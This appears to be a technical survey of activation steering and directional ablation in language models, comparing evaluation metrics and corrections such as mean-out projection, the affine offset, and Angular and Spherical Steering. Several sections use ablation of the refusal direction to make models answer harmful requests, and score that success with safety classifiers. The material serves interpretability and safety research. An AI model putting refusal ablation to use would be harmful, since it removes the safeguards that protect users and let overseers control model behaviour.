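KL divergence with the original model first is large when the edited model has lost continuations that the original would often use. With the edited model first, it is large when the edited model writes things that the original almost never would. A limit of, say, 0.2 nats with the original first would accept an edit that adds a 10% chance of a stray token at each position, even though fewer than one in a hundred 50-token paragraphs would then be free of stray tokens. Both orders use the same two distributions at each position, so calculating both takes almost no extra compute.

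Over a whole answer, the order also determines which model's text is used for the measurement. If the original comes first, both models are evaluated on the original model's answers. Every edit is then tested on the same text, which makes comparisons between edits fair, but the edited model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so the measurement can't show whether it would fall into a loop.

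### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) lets the unsteered model score the steered answer. For an answer with T tokens y₁ to y_T, the score is the cross-entropy

H = −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | preceding text),

and the perplexity is e^H. A perplexity of 16 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens. The number means little alone, so the paper also scores the unsteered model's own answer to the same prompt. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards particular values, reports 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, which is a difference of 0.14 nats per token.

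When the edited model samples its text and the original model scores it, H has an average value of

(sequence KL + entropy of the edited model's answers) / T,

with the edited model first in the KL. Entropy measures how unpredictable the edited model's own choices are. Collapse raises the KL but pushes the entropy towards zero, and the two can offset each other. After a dozen repetitions of "Here", moreover, the original model also expects another "Here", so each further repetition adds very little KL. A text that has broken down completely can therefore have an excellent perplexity.

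*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) warns of this error and of the opposite one, in which fluent but stylistically complex text gets a high perplexity. Steering that successfully makes prose more ornate would look harmful by this measure. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it doesn't measure changes in length. In the study that used the unsteered model as the scorer, one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths.

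### Repetition and gibberish

Dang and Ngo call an output degenerate if it is at least 200 bytes long and the program zlib compresses it to less than 20% of its size. Compression replaces repeated strings with short references, so looping text shrinks far more than normal prose, which compresses to between 40% and 60% of its size at this length. The word "Here" written a hundred times with spaces takes up 500 bytes and compresses to under 25 bytes, less than 5% of its size.

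The compression test needs no model, and a positive result is hard to dispute, but it misses loops that start late. If 800 bytes of normal prose precede 200 bytes of repetition, the prose alone compresses to around 400 bytes, so the whole output has a compression ratio of about 0.4. Another method is to count repeated word sequences. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) sets separate ceilings of 25% for repeated single words, 30% for pairs and 20% for sequences of four. All of these cut-offs are conventions.

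Neither approach detects nonsense that doesn't repeat, because a string of unrelated words compresses no better than a sensible paragraph. *VISPA* reports a gibberish rate separately from a repetition rate. Of the three steering techniques it compared, one produced the least gibberish and another produced the least repetition.

### Rewritten answers and exam scores

The benign rewrite rate measures how often an edit substantially changes a model's full answers to ordinary instructions. Dang and Ngo had each model answer 100 such instructions with and without the edit, always choosing the most likely token, and measured the share of characters in each pair of answers that matched in the same order. They counted an answer as rewritten if this similarity was below 0.5. With the raw direction, the rate ranged from 30% in Qwen3-4B to 88% in Gemma-2-2B.

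By contrast, the edits barely changed exam results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, no edit moved accuracy by more than 0.7 points in any of the eight models. In Gemma-2-2B, the edit that rewrote 88% of the answers raised accuracy from 56.4% to 57.1%. The model's choice on each question is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest score. An edit changes that choice only if another letter's score overtakes it, so adding the same amount to all four scores has no effect.

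Much of the rewriting seems to be paraphrase rather than severe damage that MMLU misses. The paper also tested three models on 100 school mathematics problems that require written working. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% under every condition, Llama-3.1-8B went from 82% to between 79% and 81%, and Gemma-2-9B went from 84% to 83%. The rewrite rate measures how far an edit departs from the original text, and a high rate is a reason to check quality.

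In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the raw direction rewrote 73% of benign answers, and ablating it with an offset rewrote 72%. But the two edits gave different results when a judge model compared the edited and original answers side by side. With the raw direction, the judge chose the edited answer about as often as the original. With the offset, it chose the original in 28% of comparisons and the edited answer in only 4.5%.

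Broad evaluation suites combine both kinds of test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses eleven metrics, including MMLU, a truthfulness test, a social-bias test, and ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. It tests 500 steered concepts, with 20 MMLU questions for each. This gives a reliable average for a steering method, but a single question changes a concept's MMLU score by five percentage points of accuracy, so unusual damage from one concept could easily go unnoticed.

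### Judges on broken text

Judge models can assess things that string comparisons cannot, but they are erratic on broken text. Dang and Ngo found that two standard safety classifiers agreed on fluent outputs but not on 120 degenerate outputs that Gemma-2-9B had produced in response to harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier labelled 2 of the 120 harmful (1.7%), while Llama Guard 3 labelled 118 harmful (98.3%).

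HarmBench's instructions to its classifier require an unambiguous and substantial instance of the harmful behaviour, and a page that only repeats the word "Here" does not meet that requirement. Llama Guard's verdict may depend more on the request than on the answer, although the paper does not test this.

Counting degenerate outputs as successes can create a false difference between methods. Llama Guard rated ablation successful on 64.8% of target prompts with the raw direction, and on 18.4% with the benign mean projected out of that direction. When the researchers counted degenerate outputs as failures, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%.

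Judges are also unreliable in smaller ways. The model that labelled emotions in Dang and Ngo's stories was right on 65.6% of a labelled sample. In the side-by-side comparisons, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the verdict stayed the same. Between 68% and 88% of the pairs were ties. A balanced result may therefore mean that the answers were equally good or that the judge could not distinguish them.

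### Summaries at increasing strength

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) uses most of these measures to study additive steering. The researchers steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, adding difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability at strengths from −5 to 5. To check their automatic metrics, they had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for readability, where positive strengths make the text simpler. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number, so repetition lowers it.

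| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to source | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

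Steering achieved the whole gain in simplicity by strength 0.5, with almost no loss of fluency. Between 1 and 2, fluency fell by half while the text became no simpler, and at 5 the judge rated the summaries as harder to read than the unsteered ones. Distinct-2 follows fluency fairly well, but at 0.5 it fell while fluency did not. Simpler language uses fewer different words, so this drop reflected the intended effect of steering rather than damage.

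The safe range of steering strengths depends on the property being steered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to human-written summaries stayed stable at sentiment steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but dropped substantially at toxicity steering strengths above 1. Output from larger models degraded less than output from smaller ones at the same strength.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the steering, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with the vector. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for its statements about flying over Ukraine. Steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, a small Llama model wrote that Finnair had been praised for reassuring its passengers. The sentence is fluent and not repetitive, so it would pass a compression test and probably a perplexity test.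 The averages for readability steering don't show the same order, since at strength 1.5 fluency had fallen by 0.29 and faithfulness by only 0.09. This fits the paper's observation that steering content, such as sentiment, causes more invention than steering style.

Steering can also change properties unintentionally. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not affect toxicity. The geometry of the vectors predicts these side effects poorly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured these effects between 67 behaviours in three models and found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the coupling between behaviours.

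### The smallest sufficient set

Dang and Ngo recommend reporting success on the target prompts (counting degenerate outputs as failures), the collapse rate, and a measure of how far free-form answers to benign prompts depart from the originals. Success on the target prompts reveals under-firing. The collapse rate reveals loops if it is computed on both target and benign prompts, since half of Gemma-2-9B's outputs on target prompts can collapse while its exam score barely changes. Either the rewrite rate or the sequence KL is enough to measure changes in the benign answers.

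Gibberish on the target prompts would still pass these three measurements if it didn't repeat itself, and they cannot distinguish a harmless paraphrase from the Finnair summary. Adding a judge as a fourth measurement catches most of these failures. The judge rates fluency on both sets of prompts and compares answers to benign prompts with the originals, presented in both orders and alongside any source text. First-token KL is still useful for discarding bad candidates early because a high value is evidence of damage, but a low value is only weak evidence that the rest of the answer is intact.

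## Removing the benign mean from the direction

A raw direction disturbs ordinary text when it lies partly along the benign mean, because ordinary activations then have a nonzero gate on average. The correction is to take that part out of the direction before using it. If m is the benign mean scaled to length one, the corrected direction is

u′ = unit(u − (u·m)m),

where unit scales a vector to length one. The product u·m measures how far u extends along m, and subtracting that much of m leaves a vector at right angles to it. "Mean-out direction" is a plain label for the result. Dang and Ngo call ablation along it Centered Ablation.

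The correction needs no new data, because the benign prompts are already one of the two sets used to compute the raw direction. Dang and Ngo divide each benign activation by its root mean square before averaging, so that long activations don't dominate the mean. In the three models they checked, the means with and without this step had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9997 and gave the same corrected direction. The edit keeps the same form, h′ = h − s(h·u′)u′, and the strength s is still the only setting.

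Two earlier methods also use a mean and are easy to confuse with this one. Mean-centring (2023) subtracts a mean while building a steering vector. The affine offset (2024) keeps the raw direction and changes the reference point for the edit.

### Mean-centring

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer a model with a single set of example texts. Many behaviours have no natural opposite to subtract (there is no obvious opposite of a fantasy story). They write an activation as

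x = αf + b + v,

where f represents the behaviour, α is how much of it the text shows, b is an offset shared by every activation, and v is everything else. Averaging over many examples cancels v and leaves αf + b. Since b is large and has nothing to do with the behaviour, they estimate it from the mean activation on general text and subtract it.

In a test on GPT-2-XL, b hid the differences between story genres. The researchers averaged activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looked up which tokens each average favoured. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction vector "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports vector "victorious" and "cheering".

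The centred vectors also steered better. GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments more positively and less toxically with a centred vector from loving texts than with the uncentred one. In GPT-J-6B, the researchers averaged activations over worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to a prompt that contained only the question. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy over six such tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the shared offset did not seem to predict where it would help.

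A difference of means already includes this correction, because b appears in both means and cancels. If the general text is the same as the benign prompts, mean-centring gives the raw difference of means. Mean-centring doesn't fully remove the overlap with b if the size of the shared component varies between texts. For example, if that component is 1.3 times as long in the target texts as in ordinary texts, subtracting b leaves 0.3b in the vector. The mean-out projection removes whatever is left along b.

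It is unclear why models have such a large shared component. In a forum post from a few months before the paper, *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) guesses that it preserves information about how strong each feature is. Normalisation discards length, so weak and strong versions of a feature would become identical if the activation contained nothing else. When a fixed shared component is also present, the stronger version changes the activation's direction more, and that difference remains after normalisation. If this is right, an edit that shortens the shared component also makes every other feature look stronger than it was.

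### The affine offset

Directional ablation treats a component of zero along u as the value the model uses when the behaviour is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* objects that typical activations lie far from the origin, so zero may be a value that ordinary text never produces. The paper replaces it with the value at the benign mean. In its pure ablation form, the edit becomes

h′ = h − s((h − μ₋)·u)u,

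where μ₋ is the benign mean at its full length. The complete method then adds a chosen multiple of the difference of means, so that a setting of 0 gives the average level on benign prompts and a setting of 1 gives the average level on the behaviour's prompts.

The evidence on fluency comes mostly from one model, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Ordinary directional ablation made it output strings of digits and word fragments, while the offset version produced normal sentences. The researchers edited one layer near the middle of each network, choosing it by looking at the results. A badly chosen layer gave either no effect or nonsense, so the offset alone doesn't guarantee fluent text.

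Zero is sometimes a better reference point than the mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing more and more of an image classifier's internal features at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their mean. This may be because features in such networks are often exactly zero when the pattern they detect is absent, whereas a language model's residual stream has no such resting value. *MidSteer*, a later framework for affine edits to both language models and image generators, reports better control and fewer side effects than existing steering and erasure methods.

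### One example through all three edits

With model A's vectors from the earlier example and cheerful writing as the behaviour, the benign mean is (10, 0) and the mean on cheerful texts is (13, 4). The raw direction u = (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with m = (1, 0), the benign mean scaled to length one. Projecting out the benign mean gives u − 0.6m = (0, 0.8), and scaling that to length one gives u′ = (0, 1).

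Raw ablation at full strength computes the benign mean's component along u, which is 10 × 0.6 = 6, and subtracts 6u = (3.6, 4.8). This moves the benign mean to (6.4, −4.8), a turn of about 37 degrees, although it contained no cheerfulness to remove. Ablation with the offset leaves the benign mean unchanged because it removes the component of (10, 0) − (10, 0), which is zero. Mean-out ablation also leaves it unchanged because it sets the second entry to zero, and that entry is already zero.

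For the cheerful mean, the offset computes (3, 4)·u = 5 and subtracts 5u = (3, 4), which gives exactly the benign mean. Mean-out ablation gives (13, 0) instead. The table also includes a third activation, from an ordinary text whose shared component is longer than average.

| Activation | Raw ablation | Offset | Mean-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mean (10, 0) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
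| Cheerful mean (13, 4) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (13, 0) |
| Ordinary text (12, 0) | (7.68, −5.76) | (11.28, −0.96) | (12, 0) |

Raw ablation maps the cheerful mean and the benign mean to the same point, which erases the average difference between them. But that point is far from anything the model normally produces.

The offset moves the cheerful mean exactly to the benign mean at (10, 0), while mean-out ablation moves it to (13, 0). At the last layer this difference doesn't matter in this example, because the final normalisation maps both points to the same vector. The offset does worse on the ordinary text at (12, 0). Its extra length along m counts as cheerfulness, so the edit moves the activation by 1.2 units and turns it by about 5 degrees. The final normalisation would have removed the extra length anyway, but it preserves the turn.

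### What each correction gives up

The trade-off holds in any number of dimensions. Write ω for the overlap and choose the sign of m so that u·m = ω. The raw direction then splits into two perpendicular parts:

u = ωm + √(1 − ω²) u′.

Let D be the distance between the benign mean and the behaviour's mean. The difference between them is D·u, and its component along u′ is

D(u·u′) = D√(1 − ω²).

Mean-out ablation therefore keeps the fraction √(1 − ω²) of the separation. In the example this is 0.8, or 4 of the original 5 units. In real models the loss is smaller. Gemma-2-9B, which has the highest overlap for refusal in Dang and Ngo's study (0.47), still keeps 88%. Qwen2.5-3B, with an overlap of 0.125, keeps more than 99%.

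The offset keeps the whole separation, so it acts more strongly on the behaviour's prompts, by an average factor of 1/√(1 − ω²). This factor is 1.25 in the example and 1.13 in Gemma-2-9B. Dang and Ngo measured the ratio of the two average gates, and it was within 0.06 of the prediction in all eight of their models.

The offset pays for this on ordinary text. The amount it subtracts from an activation h is

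(h − μ₋)·u = ω(a − ā) + √(1 − ω²)(h·u′),

where a is the activation's component along m and ā is the average of a over benign prompts. The first term measures how far the shared component departs from its average, which mean-out ablation ignores. The second is what mean-out ablation would subtract, slightly reduced.

Because of that reduction, the offset is gentler on some ordinary activations. An ordinary text at (10, 1) moves by 1 unit under mean-out ablation and by only 0.8 under the offset. Which edit disturbs ordinary text more depends on how ordinary activations vary. If a and h·u′ vary independently, the variance of the amount the offset subtracts is

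ω²·Var(a) + (1 − ω²)·Var(h·u′),

which exceeds the variance for mean-out ablation only if Var(a) is larger than Var(h·u′). In six of the eight models it was, by factors of 3.2 to 8.6. In the other two, both Qwen models, the variances were about equal, but their overlaps are so small that the two edits nearly coincide anyway.

For Gemma-2-9B, where the factor is 8.6, the formula gives 0.22 × 8.6 + 0.78 ≈ 2.7 times the variance, or a spread 1.6 times as wide. The measured spread of the gates on ordinary prompts was about twice as wide under the offset. Correlation between the two components could explain the remaining difference, or the gate's division by the activation's length could.

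### Benign answers in eight models

Dang and Ngo compared the three edits at the last layer, at full strength, with refusal as the target behaviour. Both corrections prevented collapse. In Gemma-2-9B, either correction reduced the collapse rate on target prompts from 50% to 1% and the collapse index from 1.03 to about 0.5. Both also largely fixed the under-firing in the two Llama models.

The corrections differ much more in how they affect ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of benign answers that each edit substantially rewrote.

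| Model | Overlap | Raw | Offset | Mean-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

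The mean-out direction preserved 12 to 40 points more benign answers than the raw direction on the four models with an overlap above 0.3. The difference was at most 5 points on the other four. The offset rewrote 39 to 46 points more answers than the mean-out direction on three of the high-overlap models. The rates were nearly equal on the fourth, Gemma-2-2B, despite its overlap of 0.32.

In both Llama models, the offset rewrote far more answers than raw ablation did, which is surprising because it brings the average gate on ordinary prompts to zero. The variance formula can't explain this, because the offset seems almost harmless at the end of the prompt. At that position in Llama-3.1-8B, the collapse index on ordinary prompts was 0.041 for the offset, 0.032 for the mean-out direction and 0.191 for the raw direction.

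The damage probably arises later, while the model is writing. Dang and Ngo fitted the offset at the end of the prompt, but ordinary activations shift once generation starts. This left the offset misplaced by 0.21 on generated text in Llama-3.1-8B and by −0.19 in Gemma-2-9B. If these shifts are in the same units as the gate, they also fit the comparison with raw ablation. Llama-3.1-8B had an average gate of −0.21 on ordinary prompts, so the shift would bring it to about zero during generation. Raw ablation would then barely affect generated text, while the offset would push all of it. In Gemma-2-9B, the average gate would move from 0.44 to 0.25, so raw ablation would be off by 0.25 and the offset by 0.19. These errors are similar in size, and the two edits did rewrite almost the same share of answers.

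Dang and Ngo measured selectivity as the average gate on the behaviour's prompts divided by the average size of the gate on benign generated tokens. Refitting the offset on generated text raised selectivity from 3.2 to 14.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.6 to 3.4 in Gemma-2-9B. The mean-out direction had selectivities of 28.3 and 6.5 in the same models, although it too came from activations at the end of the prompt. The rewrite rates in the table are for the offset without refitting, so refitting would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

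A rewritten answer isn't necessarily worse. In the two Llama models, a judge model rated the original answers slightly above the mean-out answers, by 4 and 8.5 points. The offset rewrote more than twice as many answers, but its answers were 3 points ahead of the originals in one model and 3.5 points behind in the other. About four in five of these pairs were ties. The mean-out direction had a clear advantage in quality only in Gemma-2-9B, where the judge rated the originals clearly above the offset's answers but only 2 points above the mean-out answers.

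According to one of the study's two judges, the offset changed the target behaviour significantly more often than the mean-out direction on three models and significantly less often on none. Its stronger gate explains only part of this advantage. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gates of the two edits differed by 1%, but the offset was still clearly more effective.

The comparison doesn't show which method works better in the middle of a network, where *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* applied the offset. Dang and Ngo moved the offset to the last layer and make no claim about earlier ones. The projection works at any layer, but at earlier layers the length of the shared component can affect the layers that follow, so the difference between (13, 0) and (10, 0) may matter.

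### More elaborate directions

Dang and Ngo tested whether a direction still needs centring when it comes from a more powerful method than a difference of means. They used gradient descent to search for the direction whose removal makes the two prompt sets most alike after the final normalisation. One version compared only the means of the two sets, and others compared their whole distributions.

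In the Llama and Qwen models, the search returned another difference of means, with each activation weighted according to its length after ablation. On Llama-3.1-8B this direction worked much better than the raw one, but Dang and Ngo attribute the whole gain to the normalisation, which had implicitly centred the direction. Projecting the benign mean out of the reweighted difference gave almost exactly the mean-out direction, with cosines of at least 0.999. The projection gives the same benefit with one line of arithmetic. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions from the search still made 2% to 18% of outputs collapse, depending on the version.

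### Which mean to remove

The projection works only with the benign mean, because the pooled mean of the benign and target activations contains half of the difference that the direction is supposed to capture. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and Ngo calculated that ablation after projecting out the pooled mean would change the first token on at most 7% of target prompts.

The geometry explains part of the failure. When both sets have the same size, the pooled mean lies halfway between their means, so a direction perpendicular to it satisfies

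u′·μ₊ = −u′·μ₋.

Ablation then moves the average benign activation as far as the average target activation, but in the opposite direction. In the cheerful example, the pooled mean is (11.5, 2) and the corrected direction is about (−0.17, 0.99). The cheerful mean has a component of 1.71 along this direction, and the benign mean has a component of −1.71. The correct projection removes the benign mean instead of the pooled mean, which makes the components 4 and 0.

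Mistakenly removing the pooled mean instead of the benign mean should matter less in Gemma-2-9B, where the cosine between the two means was 0.99, than in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 0.87 and 0.83, respectively.

Additive steering has the same problem when a projection removes a component that the behaviour depends on. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) built vectors from activations averaged over both the prompt and the answer, then projected out the main axis of difference between positive and negative examples at the boundary between prompt and answer. Steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points across models. A projection is therefore safe only if the removed component has little to do with the behaviour. A benign mean would not meet that condition if the prompts used to compute it already show some of the behaviour.

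The choice of reference text also affects what a mean-centred vector represents. When ojorgensen subtracted the general mean from the average activation on sports stories, the top tokens included "swirling", "clenched" and "flames", which suggest dramatic fiction more than sport. Subtracting the mean over stories of several genres instead gave "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". Ordinary instructions are a sensible reference if the edited model will mostly answer instructions, but other stories are probably better if it will write stories.

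### Four emotions

Refusal suits directional ablation because the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses. On refusal prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the gate along the mean-out direction was 0.27 at the first generated token and between 0.09 and 0.13 afterwards. Emotional tone has no such decision point, so Dang and Ngo's experiments with happiness, sadness, anger and fear test the correction on a harder kind of behaviour.

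The researchers computed each direction from 120 stories per emotion, sampling 16 activations from each story. They then ablated an emotion's direction while the models wrote stories on 40 new topics, with instructions that the main character should feel that emotion. To measure side effects, they also asked for stories about the other emotions and gave the models 50 ordinary instructions.

The correction reduced the side effects, as it had for refusal. In Gemma-2-9B at full strength, raw directions rewrote 54% to 66% of ordinary answers, depending on the emotion, and mean-out directions rewrote 32% to 36%. In each of the eight models, ranking the four emotions by overlap gave the same order as ranking them by how much the projection reduced unwanted token changes in stories about the other emotions. Two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24, so chance is unlikely to explain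 a match in all eight models. The largest side effect was for happiness in Qwen2.5-3B, where ablating the raw direction changed the top-ranked token at 37% of positions in the other stories. The projection reduced this to 13%.

The intended effect was much weaker. The next table gives averages for happiness, sadness and fear in three models. "Words" is the change in how often the emotion's vocabulary appeared, and "tone" is the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge model labeled the story with that emotion. The collapse figures are for the worst combination of model and emotion.

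| Direction | Strength | Words | Tone | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | −14% | −1.1 | 0% |
| Raw | 2 | −26% | −10.6 | 0% |
| Raw | 3 | +470% | −21.4 | 55% |
| Mean-out | 1 | −24% | −3.6 | 0% |
| Mean-out | 2 | −43% | −10.8 | 0% |
| Mean-out | 3 | −60% | −19.2 | 5% |

At every strength, the mean-out direction removed more of the emotion's words than the raw direction did, and at strength 3 it mostly avoided the loops. It did not remove more of the tone, except perhaps at strength 1, where the changes are too small to mean much. Each combination of model and emotion had only 40 stories, so a single story shifts the result by 2.5 points, and the judge was often wrong about the emotion in the first place.

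The emotion direction captures mainly vocabulary, and a model that cannot use the word "melancholy" can still write a sad story by describing an empty chair at the dinner table. Ablating the mean-out direction changed the top-ranked token at only 5% to 15% of positions in an emotion's own stories, whereas for refusal it changed the first token on 70% to 97% of target prompts. Centring corrects where the edit acts, but it can't make a direction influence the behaviour more than the model's representation allows.

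Adding an emotion also had a limited effect. The researchers steered stories whose prompts mentioned no emotion, using a strength of −2, which amplifies the component instead of removing it. The share that the judge assigned to the chosen emotion rose by at most 27.5 points, and none of the text collapsed.

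## Preserving the length of activations

### Why length counts before the last layer

In the cheerful example, mean-out ablation left an activation of length 13 and the offset left one of length 10, a difference that matters only if more layers follow the edit. Each layer of a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model contains two modules. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each module F reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the stream itself, which nobody has normalised:

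h_next = h + F(N(h)).

Multiplying h by 1.2 doesn't change N(h), so the module's output doesn't change either. But the module now adds that output to a longer vector, which changes that vector's direction less.

Suppose an activation has length 10. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to it increases the length to √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. Ablating a direction whose cosine similarity with the activation is 0.6 removes a component of length 6 and leaves a length of √(10² − 6²) = 8. Rotating the activation keeps its length at 10. If a later module then adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to each of these results, it turns the shorter ones by a larger angle.

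| Edit | Length afterwards | Turn caused by the later 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 10 | 26.6° |
| Addition | 14.1 | 19.5° |
| Ablation | 8 | 32.0° |

Later layers have less influence after this addition and more after the ablation. (The edit also turns the module's input and so changes its output, which the example ignores.)

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the general formula for additive steering:

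‖h + a·u‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + (2a(h·u) + a²) / ‖h‖²).

The change in length depends on the strength and on how far the activation already extends along u. Addition can shorten an activation that points away from u. For example, if an activation has length 10 and a component of −6 along u, addition with a = 5 reduces its length to 8.1. Full ablation never lengthens an activation, because it multiplies the length by √(1 − κ²), where κ is the gate.

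### How length varies

Because every module adds to the residual stream, activations tend to get longer with depth. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe the growth as exponential. A later profile of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, looks less regular. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found fast growth in the early layers, a stable stretch in the middle and a steep rise near the output. (They also wrote *Centered Ablation*, the source of the last-layer results above.)

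Adding a steering vector with a fixed strength has a different effect at each layer because the length of activations varies between layers. A vector of length 10, added at right angles, turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees but one of length 100 by less than 6. A strength tuned at one layer is therefore a poor guide to the right strength at another.

Length also varies between texts at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through seven models. The standard deviation of the length was 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma-2-9B. They suspect that Gemma varies more because it also normalises each module's output before adding it to the stream. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt often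 has a much longer activation than the other tokens. A method that preserves length therefore has to keep each activation's own length, since there is no standard length to restore.

The length of an activation does not seem to encode the behaviours that people steer. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length one, and from the length alone. Scaling to length one never changed accuracy by more than a percentage point. Classifiers that used only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing. This supports steering by changing only the direction of activations, but length could still affect how the network computes even if it carries no information about these behaviours.

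Vu and Nguyen argue that normalisation makes any earlier edit "effectively norm-preserving", so that addition and ablation are special cases of rotation. This is true of the next module's input, but the residual stream itself still has the changed length when later modules add their outputs to it.

### Angular Steering

Angular Steering rotates activations within one fixed plane and leaves their components outside it unchanged. Vu and Nguyen compute a candidate direction as a difference of means at two points in each layer, just after the normalisation before attention and just after the one before the MLP. The first axis of the plane, b₁, is the candidate most similar to the others on average. To get the second axis, b₂, they take the first principal component of all the candidates and remove its part along b₁.

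Let p be the part of h that lies in this plane. The plane allows two kinds of rotation. The first turns p by a chosen angle φ from wherever it was:

h′ = h − p + R(φ)p,

where R(φ) is an ordinary two-dimensional rotation. The second, which Vu and Nguyen use in practice, turns p to a chosen position θ:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

For example, let h = (3, 4, 12), with the first two entries along b₁ and b₂ and the third for everything else. Its length is 13, and the part in the plane has length 5. Turning that part by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3, 12), and turning it to the 90-degree position gives (0, 5, 12). Both results have length 13. Ablating b₁ would give (0, 4, 12), with length 12.6.

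Rotation leaves the part of an activation outside the plane unchanged, which limits how far it can turn the whole vector. In this example, most of the activation lies outside the plane, so even reversing the part inside it, to (−3, −4, 12), turns the whole vector by only about 45 degrees.

An adaptive version rotates an activation only if its component along b₁ is positive. For example, if b₁ represents cheerfulness, the method doesn't change activations that already point away from cheerfulness.

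Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the normalised inputs of the attention and MLP modules rather than to the residual stream. Length matters there because the modules don't normalise their inputs again, so a longer input would change the size of their internal values. The residual stream can still change length, because rotating a module's input changes its output.

They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with refusal as the target behaviour, moving θ around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees. They measured side effects on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. The adaptive version mostly kept accuracy near the unsteered level, and sometimes above it. With 100 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the apparent gains may be noise. However, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell on all six benchmarks when θ was between 160 and 280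 degrees. Part of the drop in mathematics came from correct answers in the wrong format.

The version without the mask did much worse on small models. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B often produced incoherent text over a wide part of the circle, with stock phrases in Chinese or other languages in reply to English prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity was well above the unsteered level over more than half of the circle. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference between unrelated features that small models pack into the same plane. Both versions use the same rotation formula and preserve the length of activations, so the mask must have improved the text in some other way, probably by editing fewer activations.

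### Spherical Steering

Spherical Steering has no fixed plane. Each activation turns directly towards the steering direction along the shortest arc on a sphere whose radius is the activation's own length. If ψ is the angle between h and u, and t is the share of that angle to cover, the edit is

h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)ψ) · h/‖h‖ + sin(tψ) · u] / sin ψ.

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points along u. For example, h = (10, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8) are 53.1 degrees apart. At t = 0.5, the activation turns by 26.6 degrees to (8.94, 4.47) and keeps its length of 10.

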